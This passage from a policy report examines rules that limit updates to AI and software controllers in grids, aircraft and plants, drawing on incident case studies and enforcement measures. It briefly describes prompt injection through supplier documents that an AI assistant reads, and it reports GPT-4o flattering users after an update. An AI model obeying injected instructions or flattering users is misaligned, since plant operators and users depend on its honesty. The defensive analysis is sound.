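Version 3.27 changed what the software did, so a bounded-updates rule would have required a full review. That review might have prevented the disruption if the reviewers had considered the whole fleet. If they had rejected the version outright, though, drivers would have kept the ability to restart a train with a dangerous fault. The result could also have depended on how Siemens wrote the software, because if a table listed the response to each fault, changing the low-frequency entry from "driver" to "technician" would have looked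 like a change of setting.

Installing the new version gradually limited the damage, because about half of the affected trains still had the old one. The operator and Siemens decided not to restore the old version on the others because they feared that doing so would leave fewer trains fit for service. Siemens instead developed a patch that let the trains restart by themselves once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz.

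### Repair work without a permit in Chile

On 25 February 2025, Chile lost its entire interconnected grid after relays disconnected a healthy power line whose two 500 kV circuits were carrying about 1,800 MW from north to south. *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), the national grid coordinator's official study, gives the sequence. Both circuits opened at 15:15. Power surged through the smaller parallel lines, and their relays disconnected them too. The southern part of the grid collapsed about five seconds later and the northern part after about four minutes, for a total loss of 11,066 MW.

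The relays used differential protection, which compares the current entering one end of a line with the current leaving the other. On a healthy line the two match. The relays at each end must compare measurements taken at the same instant, which they exchange over a communications channel. At 50 Hz, if one end's measurements are 1 millisecond late, two equal currents appear to differ by about 31% of their size. At 5 milliseconds, the apparent difference is 141%, which looks like a serious fault.

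The communications module for one set of these relays had failed at 13:35 that day, but a redundant set was still protecting the line. Staff at Interchile, which owns the line, were trying to restore the failed channel when the first set resynchronised and tripped both circuits. A timing error of the kind just described could explain the trip, but Interchile told the coordinator that it did not yet know the cause.

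Staff needed authorisation to work on the protection equipment. Interchile had reported the failed module, but the coordinator said the company did the work without notice and "without the corresponding work permit" (AméricaEconomía, *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver*, 2025). In the coordinator's view, a request that declared the risk would have let it take precautions, and the failure would not have spread. For example, the coordinator could have reduced the flow on the line so that the grid could survive losing both circuits instead of only one.

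The coordinator ran the grid that collapsed, so it has an interest in this account. *A casi dos años del apagón del 25F, aún no se zanja* (Peña, 2026) reports that responsibility for paying compensation was still unsettled in late November 2026 and cites an expert's estimate of $120 million to $140 million.

A bounded-updates rule would probably have made no difference, since the study attributes the trip to work on a communications channel rather than to a new setting or model. As at Flixborough, the danger came from work done without the review meant for it. A rule for AI systems could have the same gap if it covers weights and settings but not work such as reconnecting a sensor or restarting a server.

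The study found some bad settings elsewhere. The coordinator planned to order three companies to correct low-frequency protection at their power plants because it did not meet the national standard.

### Old control modes in Spain and Portugal

More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 when the grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

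ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel on the blackout. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections. It did not trace the blackout to a software update.

One of the gaps concerned reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the real power they produced. If such a plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, and the voltage rises. A plant that controlled voltage would respond by absorbing more.

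Protection settings on both conventional and electronic equipment contributed to the cascade, according to Agora Energiewende, a think tank. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* adds that inverter protection also disconnected rooftop solar panels. The difficulty arose partly because Spain let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe. A relay set to trip at 440 kV would have a 20 kV margin above the normal limit elsewhere but only 5 kV in Spain.

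Grid operators' routine attempts to damp the oscillations earlier that day also raised the voltage, as Agora Energiewende explains. They had connected more lines and changed how power flowed to France. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denies any wrongdoing.

A bounded-updates rule would have made no difference that day, because nobody was installing an update, but it might have slowed the fix afterwards. Raising a relay's trip level only changes a setting, but moving a solar plant from a fixed ratio to voltage control changes how its controller works. The plant would need a full review unless engineers had approved both modes in advance. Reviewing hundreds of plants separately could take years, so regulators would do better to approve the new mode once for each type of equipment and then check its settings at each site.

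### The limit that rose on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's change to the 737 MAX is the kind that a bounded-updates rule is best at catching. A function called MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the aircraft's tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force, as in a tight turn.

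In 2016, flight tests showed that the 737 MAX also needed MCAS at low speed. Boeing raised the limit on stabiliser movement per activation to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition, which left MCAS dependent on a single angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. The stabiliser can tilt a little under 5 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two uncorrected activations could now move it to its limit, compared with eight before the change.

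Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing only partly reassessed the hazard after raising the limit. It assumed pilots would recognise a wrong activation and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

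If the FAA had approved 0.6 degrees as a maximum, a change to 2.5 would have exceeded it and needed a full review. Removing the g-force condition would also have needed a full review, because it changed the logic. However, Boeing made both changes before the FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, so a rule that covered only in-service updates would not have applied. A review would also have had to consider a faulty sensor and repeated activations, which the earlier analysis had not assessed properly.

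Boeing fixed MCAS with new software that compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. Lowering the limit again would not have added either function.

### Returning to older software on the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying over the Gulf of Mexico pitched down without any command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa, and 15 people were reported injured, according to the law firm bulletin *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (Clyde & Co, 2025). Airbus found that one of the computers that control pitch and roll was vulnerable to solar flares if it ran software version L104, according to an Airbus notice quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and software normally has to detect and correct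 such errors.

EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, describes the weakness as "introduced by a software update". In its current directive, EASA calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in what happened on the flight. It also warns that, at worst, a similar movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can withstand.

On 28 November, Airbus called for urgent fixes to about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the fleet. The emergency order from EASA (2025) listed version L104 as affected and the earlier L103+ as fit for use. For most aircraft, the fix was to reload the earlier version, which took a few hours. Airbus said on 1 December that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

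L104 was new flight-control software, so a bounded-updates rule would have required a full review. Aviation rules already required one, and the weakness still got through. A strict lock on software would have kept L104 out of service, but it would also have blocked every useful update Airbus has made.

The case is stronger evidence for keeping an approved earlier version ready. But reloading L103+ was itself a software change, so a bounded-updates rule that lists only settings would require a full review of such a return just when staff needed to act quickly. Approving a return to the previous version in advance would make sense, provided that the equipment around it has not changed. The British trains show that the previous version may have problems of its own.

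### Computing outages as analogies

Two computing failures are useful comparisons, although neither involved a controller for dangerous equipment. In both, engineers distributed a data file that changed how a program behaved, much as a new weights file would.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. The company released new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent files describing new threats to every customer at once, because it regarded them as configuration data, not code. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

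According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the file that caused the crash used a template with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never needed to read the missing value. The new file required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

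CrowdStrike had treated the file much as a bounded-updates rule treats a setting. The company allowed certain kinds of content, checked each file and sent it out quickly. The rule would have prevented the crash only if the approved range had matched what engineers had tested. They had tested the last field only when it was set to "accept anything". The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

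Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare regenerates a file that lists the model's input features. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database to improve security. A query that built the file then returned duplicate rows, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than the 200 that the software could accept.

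The software enforced the limit of 200 by crashing, which made many websites unreachable for about three hours, until engineers stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier file. On an older version of Cloudflare's system, the program kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots turned away real people.

A bounded-updates rule could have prevented this outage if the software had checked each new file before using it and kept the old one when the check failed. On a power grid, which has no safe off state, a limit that shuts down the controller might be worse than no limit. The original change, to database permissions, also looked unrelated to the model, so a reviewer would have had to know that the model's inputs depended on those permissions.

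### Failures after updates to AI systems

A failed Tesla update is a closer example because it affected a physical system that uses neural networks. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to some customers. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. Tesla cancelled the release, returned cars to the earlier version and sent out a corrected one within about two days. It later formally recalled 11,704 cars and said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

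According to Tesla's recall notice, the update had interrupted communication between two chips in the car's computer. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and estimated the speed of other vehicles incorrectly. By this account, the fault was in the software around the networks, not in their weights. A rule that locked only the weights would have allowed the update, but a bounded-updates rule covering the whole system would have required a full review.

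In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with changes to its training, and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

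This incident is a better analogy for retraining a reactor controller, because the new weights themselves caused the problem and passed the tests. But the chatbot's users noticed the fault within days, whereas if retraining made a coolant-control network perform worse in cold weather, the fault might go unnoticed for months.

### What the sample leaves out

The table gives the most likely effect of a bounded-updates rule in each case, assuming a full review would have been competent but imperfect.

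| Case | What changed, or did not | Review | Likely effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornsea wind farm, 2019 | A software fix was still waiting | Simulations and partial tests, with heavy reliance on the owner's certification | None on the day; a slower fix afterwards |
| Small British generators, 2019 | Some owners may have left old trip levels in place | Regulators had already approved new levels | None without a duty to update |
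| British trains, 2019 | New software needed a technician to unlock it | Gave too little weight to a fault affecting the whole fleet | Might have prevented the lock-outs |
| Chile, 2025 | Staff worked on a relay's communications | No work permit, according to the coordinator | None |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Old control modes and protection settings stayed in use | No update to review | None on the day; possibly a slower remedy |
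| Boeing 737 MAX, 2016 | The MCAS limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | Incomplete reassessment | Might have prevented the crashes if it had applied during design |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | New software introduced a weakness | Full aviation approval | Little; could delay the return to older software |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (analogy) | A data file used an untested field | Automatic check with a wrong assumption | Prevented only if limits matched the tests |
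| Cloudflare, 2025 (analogy) | A model's feature file grew too large | Engineers changed a database, not the model | Prevented if the software had kept the old file |

These results can't be used to calculate a success rate. The cases are well known because they went badly, nobody investigates updates that worked, and three of the rows come from one afternoon in Britain. Suppose engineers make 10,000 updates a year, of which 5 cause an accident and 50 prevent one. Investigators would write five reports about the harmful updates and probably none about the 50 that prevented accidents. Anyone who read only those reports would conclude that updates should be much harder to make, even though these updates prevented ten times as many accidents as they caused.

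Like accident investigations generally, the sample also leaves out cases where a review stopped a dangerous update. To judge a rule fairly, researchers would need records of every proposed update, including those that reviewers rejected and those that caused no trouble.

Hindsight also makes reviews look more effective than they are. Beforehand, a reviewer would have had many questions to consider besides what happens when every train loses its supply frequency at once. The A320 software went through one of the strictest approval systems in any industry.

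The sample is weakest on learned controllers, since none of the main cases involved one. The X-15-3's controller did adjust itself, but nobody had installed a bad update before the crash. Engineers can usually trace a failure in conventional software to a line of code or a missing value. If a retrained network supplied too little coolant on a cold day, investigators might struggle to separate the effect of the new weights from that of a dirty pipe or a bad sensor, especially if the plant had not kept the old version for comparison.

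## Enforcing update limits on a live system

Some of the failures described earlier involved work that bypassed a review, and others involved changes that passed a faulty check. A rule that allows only listed settings to change therefore needs a procedure that staff can't easily skip and equipment that blocks any other change.

### One change from request to operation

Suppose technicians have just cleaned the reactor's cooling pipes. While the pipes were dirty, the plant multiplied the network's coolant command by a correction factor of 1.08. An engineer now wants to lower the factor to 1.04, which is within the approved range of 1.00 to 1.12.

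In the request, the engineer gives the reason for the change and the evidence for it, such as how much heat each litre of coolant now removes. The engineer then puts the new value in a file with a version number and the controller's identity, and adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the file's contents and a secret key. The controller checks the signature with a matching public key. It rejects a file that someone has altered or resent, or one meant for another reactor. But a valid signature doesn't show that the new value is a good one, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign a file.

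A separate program, the checker, compares the file with the list of permitted settings. It would reject a file of new weights, because weights aren't on the list. It also limits the combined effect of several settings. Suppose the correction factor and the temperature offset together may lower the coolant flow by at most 3 litres a minute from the approved baseline of 54, for a standard set of readings. A recent change to the offset has already lowered the network's own command from 50 to 48.8, so a factor of 1.04 would give a flow of 50.8, 3.2 below the baseline. The checker rejects the file, and the engineer uses 1.05 instead, pending a full review of the lower value.

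The checker can't detect whether the technicians cleaned all the pipes. If they missed half of them, a value of 1.05 is within every limit but still supplies too little coolant. A second person should therefore check the measurements before signing the file, which the controller won't accept without both signatures. This helps less if both people trust the same bad record. A reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes lets through 10 of every 100 wrong requests. If 20 of those 100 come from an outdated drawing that the reviewer also relies on, all 20 get through along with 8 of the other 80, for a total of 28.

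For the next week, a computer calculates the flow that the new factor would produce, while the old factor stays in use. This trial would catch a gross mistake, such as software that applies the factor twice. Like a trial of a retrained network, it can't show how the reactor would respond, or how the new factor would perform in weather that doesn't occur that week.

The plant then introduces the new factor at a low production rate. A company with many similar machines can update a few of them first, but a small group may not reveal a fault quickly. If a faulty update causes trouble about once in 500 turbine-days, ten wind turbines have a 13% chance of revealing it within a week, and a hundred have a 75% chance. Neither group would reveal a fault that appears only under a rare condition that affects every machine at once, such as the low supply frequency that stopped the British trains.

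Engineers also decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, for example a reactor temperature 2 °C higher than expected for ten minutes. The controller keeps the previous file, so restoring the old factor of 1.08 takes seconds. But that factor suited dirty pipes, so someone also has to check that the rollback is safe.

### Why the checker must be separate

If the limits are part of the program they are meant to protect, anyone who can replace the program can remove them. According to the FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), attackers did this at one US site by loading a file that kept the controller's normal logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Operators might well have seen nothing unusual, since the attackers in this campaign also disabled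 alarms and altered the data on control-room displays.

The checker should also be independent of the model's supplier. A supplier that writes both the model and the checker can make the same mistake in each, as CrowdStrike did, and an intruder in its systems could alter both. The supplier also has a commercial reason to want its updates accepted. The supplier's signature shows where an update came from, but the plant's own signature should authorise the change.

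The AI system should have no access to the checker or the signing keys. An attacker can hide instructions in supplier documents or emails that an AI assistant reads before drafting settings. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the US government's current term for AI, recommends designing any system that reads untrusted material so that it cannot change settings without human validation.

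### Small changes that add up

A checker that compares each new value only with the previous one can let a setting move far from its starting value. For example, twelve monthly increases of 2% compound to about 27% (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27).

In the earlier example, the company requires at least 0.30 seconds between the two relays. Suppose an engineer raises the downstream relay's time multiplier by 2% every month to reduce needless trips.

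| Monthly increases | Downstream time multiplier | Margin at 2,000 A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.345 s |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.320 s |
| 7 | 0.115 | 0.301 s |
| 8 | 0.117 | 0.294 s |
| 12 | 0.127 | 0.265 s |

The eighth increase violates the requirement, although it is no larger in percentage terms than the first. A limit of 15% above the approved baseline would prevent it. The FDA similarly advises comparing each retrained model with the original device.

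Only a full review should be able to change the baseline. If routine approvals could also change it, the 15% limit would start again from each new value. The plant also needs a record of every change, including temporary ones, because a technician who restores a controller from the wrong backup can undo months of approved changes.

### Locking the program with a key

Some controllers have a physical key switch that an attacker cannot turn over the network. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* (2021), an article by the security company Dragos, describes the switch's positions on Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controller.

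| Key position | Can outsiders change values? | Can they change the program? |
|---|---|---|
| RUN | Only if the program opens a window for it | No |
| REMOTE | Yes | No |
| PROGRAM | Yes | Yes |

A fourth position, STOP, halts the program.

REMOTE is close to a bounded-updates policy built into hardware, but it sets no numerical limits, so the program still has to check each value it receives. It would also give little protection if a supplier stored a neural network's weights among the values, because anyone with access could then replace the network without touching the program. The weights need to be in the memory that the key protects.

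Manufacturers also use the same word for different things. Rockwell Automation's *Controller Operation Modes* explains that Rockwell controllers allow program edits in "remote run" mode but block them in "run" mode, while still exchanging data with other controllers. A company-wide instruction to leave the key in "remote" would therefore protect the program on a Triconex controller but expose it on a Rockwell one.

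A key switch protects a controller only if staff keep it in the right position. In 2017 attackers loaded malicious software onto the safety controllers at an oil refinery in the Middle East, where the key had been left in the programming position. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* attributes the attack to Russian actors. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, also blamed the customer for connecting the safety system to a wider company network, according to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. Schneider had an interest in blaming the customer, but a US government advisory, ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), also states that the malware needed the key in the programming position. The advisory recommends locked cabinets and an alarm whenever the key is set to PROGRAM.

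Turning the key back to run mode locks in whatever program the controller holds, even a bad one, so the FBI, CISA and other agencies warn staff to validate the file first. Someone also has to travel to the switch for each program update, which is a burden at an unstaffed substation.

### Attacks through the update channel

Attackers can use any channel that delivers updates. On 29 December 2025, they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's national incident-response team, describes how they used the equipment's own upload function. Most of the farms had Hitachi remote-supervision controllers that still accepted the default login. The attackers uploaded firmware with 240 meaningless bytes inserted where the program starts, which made the controllers crash and restart endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity,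 but grid operators lost contact with them.

Newer versions of the firmware could check an update's signature, but the check was off by default and nobody had turned it on. Even if they had, attackers could have bypassed it through a flaw that was only fixed in version 13.7.7, so the farms needed to install that update before they could rely on the check to keep bad updates out.

The same attackers entered a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power. The recovery is good evidence for keeping backups ready, but the reset erased the controllers' logs. Staff thought a contractor had made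 a mistake, so they began the recovery while the attackers were still in the network. A plant should therefore store logs and backups elsewhere, and check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it.

### Patches that cannot wait

Slow updating is also a security risk because it leaves known flaws open. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using largely automated AI tools against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The methods in the warning target office networks and cloud services, so they are only indirect evidence of danger to plant controllers. But attackers can move from one kind of system to another, and the attackers in Poland reached the heating plant through a wind farm's cellular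 router.

How fast a plant should patch depends on how exposed it is to attack. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each week of exploiting a published flaw. A quick patch takes two weeks and has a 3% chance of causing a serious failure. A full review takes 26 weeks and reduces that chance to 0.5%. The total risk is about 5% with the quick patch and 23% with the full review. If the plant disconnects the controller from outside networks and cuts the weekly chance of attack to 0.05%, the total risk is about 3% with the quick patch and 2% with the full review, so the full review becomes the safer choice.

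A bounded-updates rule would require a full review of every security patch, since a patch is new software. The rule would therefore need an emergency route, and existing rules and guidance offer some models. The FBI, CISA and other agencies advise installing patches during planned downtime, but accept that patches for flaws attackers are already exploiting may be needed sooner. Under NERC's CIP-007 standard, grid companies must assess new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each one or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. US nuclear plants may depart from their licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would be adequate, but a licensed senior operator must approve the departure.

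An emergency route for AI controllers could postpone most of the review but still require the signature, the second person and a tested rollback. Engineers can also replay a month of recorded readings through the patched controller to check that its commands are unchanged, since a security patch shouldn't alter them. The replay is quick but could miss timing faults. The patch must not contain new weights, or the supplier could use the emergency route to avoid review of a new model.

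The full review should follow by a fixed date. If the review is late, isolating the controller or switching to conventional control is better than automatic rollback, which would remove the patch and reopen the flaw. Managers should track how many updates use the emergency route. If half of them do, the normal process is probably too slow.

### Signatures that may need replacing

The update procedure relies on signatures that attackers can't forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and didn't mention signatures, so a plant can't tell from the statement whether its controllers are affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum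 computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

Industrial controllers often stay in service for decades, so they need a way to change signature methods. The change is itself an update, which the controller will normally check with the old method, so the plant has to switch before attackers can break that method. It then has to disable the old method, or attackers who break it later could sign their own files. Requiring two signatures from different methods would give some protection in the meantime. If the old method is fixed in the hardware, the plant may have to replace the controller or rely on a key switch and visits by technicians.

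The US National Security Agency is pressing operators of national security systems to build in this flexibility (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). It also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The advice is for government systems, but its first step, an inventory of the cryptography in use (R Street Institute, *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*, 2026), would also suit a power company or chemical plant.

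### Models on a supplier's computers

None of these local checks can stop a supplier from replacing a model that runs on the supplier's own computers. CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can work on site without a continuous connection to the supplier. If it can, the plant can hold the approved weights itself and treat a new version like any other update.

If the plant can't block the supplier's updates itself, it has to rely more on the contract. The contract should name the exact version, forbid changes without the plant's consent and keep security patches separate from new models. It should also require enough notice before the supplier withdraws a version. If the supplier gives three months' notice and the plant needs six to review the replacement, the plant will spend three months without an approved model.

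A contract offers compensation after a breach but cannot prevent one. The plant can check for changes by regularly sending the model a fixed set of readings and comparing the answers with earlier ones, if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If a new version differs on 1% of readings, 500 test readings have more than a 99% chance of revealing it. If it differs on only one in 100,000, the chance is about 0.5%. The supplier could also recognise a fixed test, so the plant should mix it with ordinary readings. Smaller utilities that can't get such terms could buy together or keep hosted models away from direct control.

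### Staff and costs

Approving ranges in advance can save a lot of work. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has 20 AI models and changes one setting in each every month. If a change within an approved range takes six hours of staff time, the year's changes take 1,440 hours, or slightly less than one full-time job. If each change needed a 40-hour review, they would take 9,600 hours, or about six jobs. Retraining each model once a year, with a 300-hour review each time, would add 6,000 hours, or nearly four jobs. These figures exclude the initial work of setting the ranges.

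Qualified reviewers are harder to find than the hours of work suggest. A reviewer of a retrained coolant network has to understand both the reactor and machine learning, and should not be the person who trained it. A small plant may have nobody who qualifies. Emergency patches at night also require a second person on call. Companies could share reviewers, though outsiders would know less about each plant.

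CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A plant that plans to return to manual control after a bad update should therefore pay for regular practice, including shifts in which operators run its reactor with the AI switched off.
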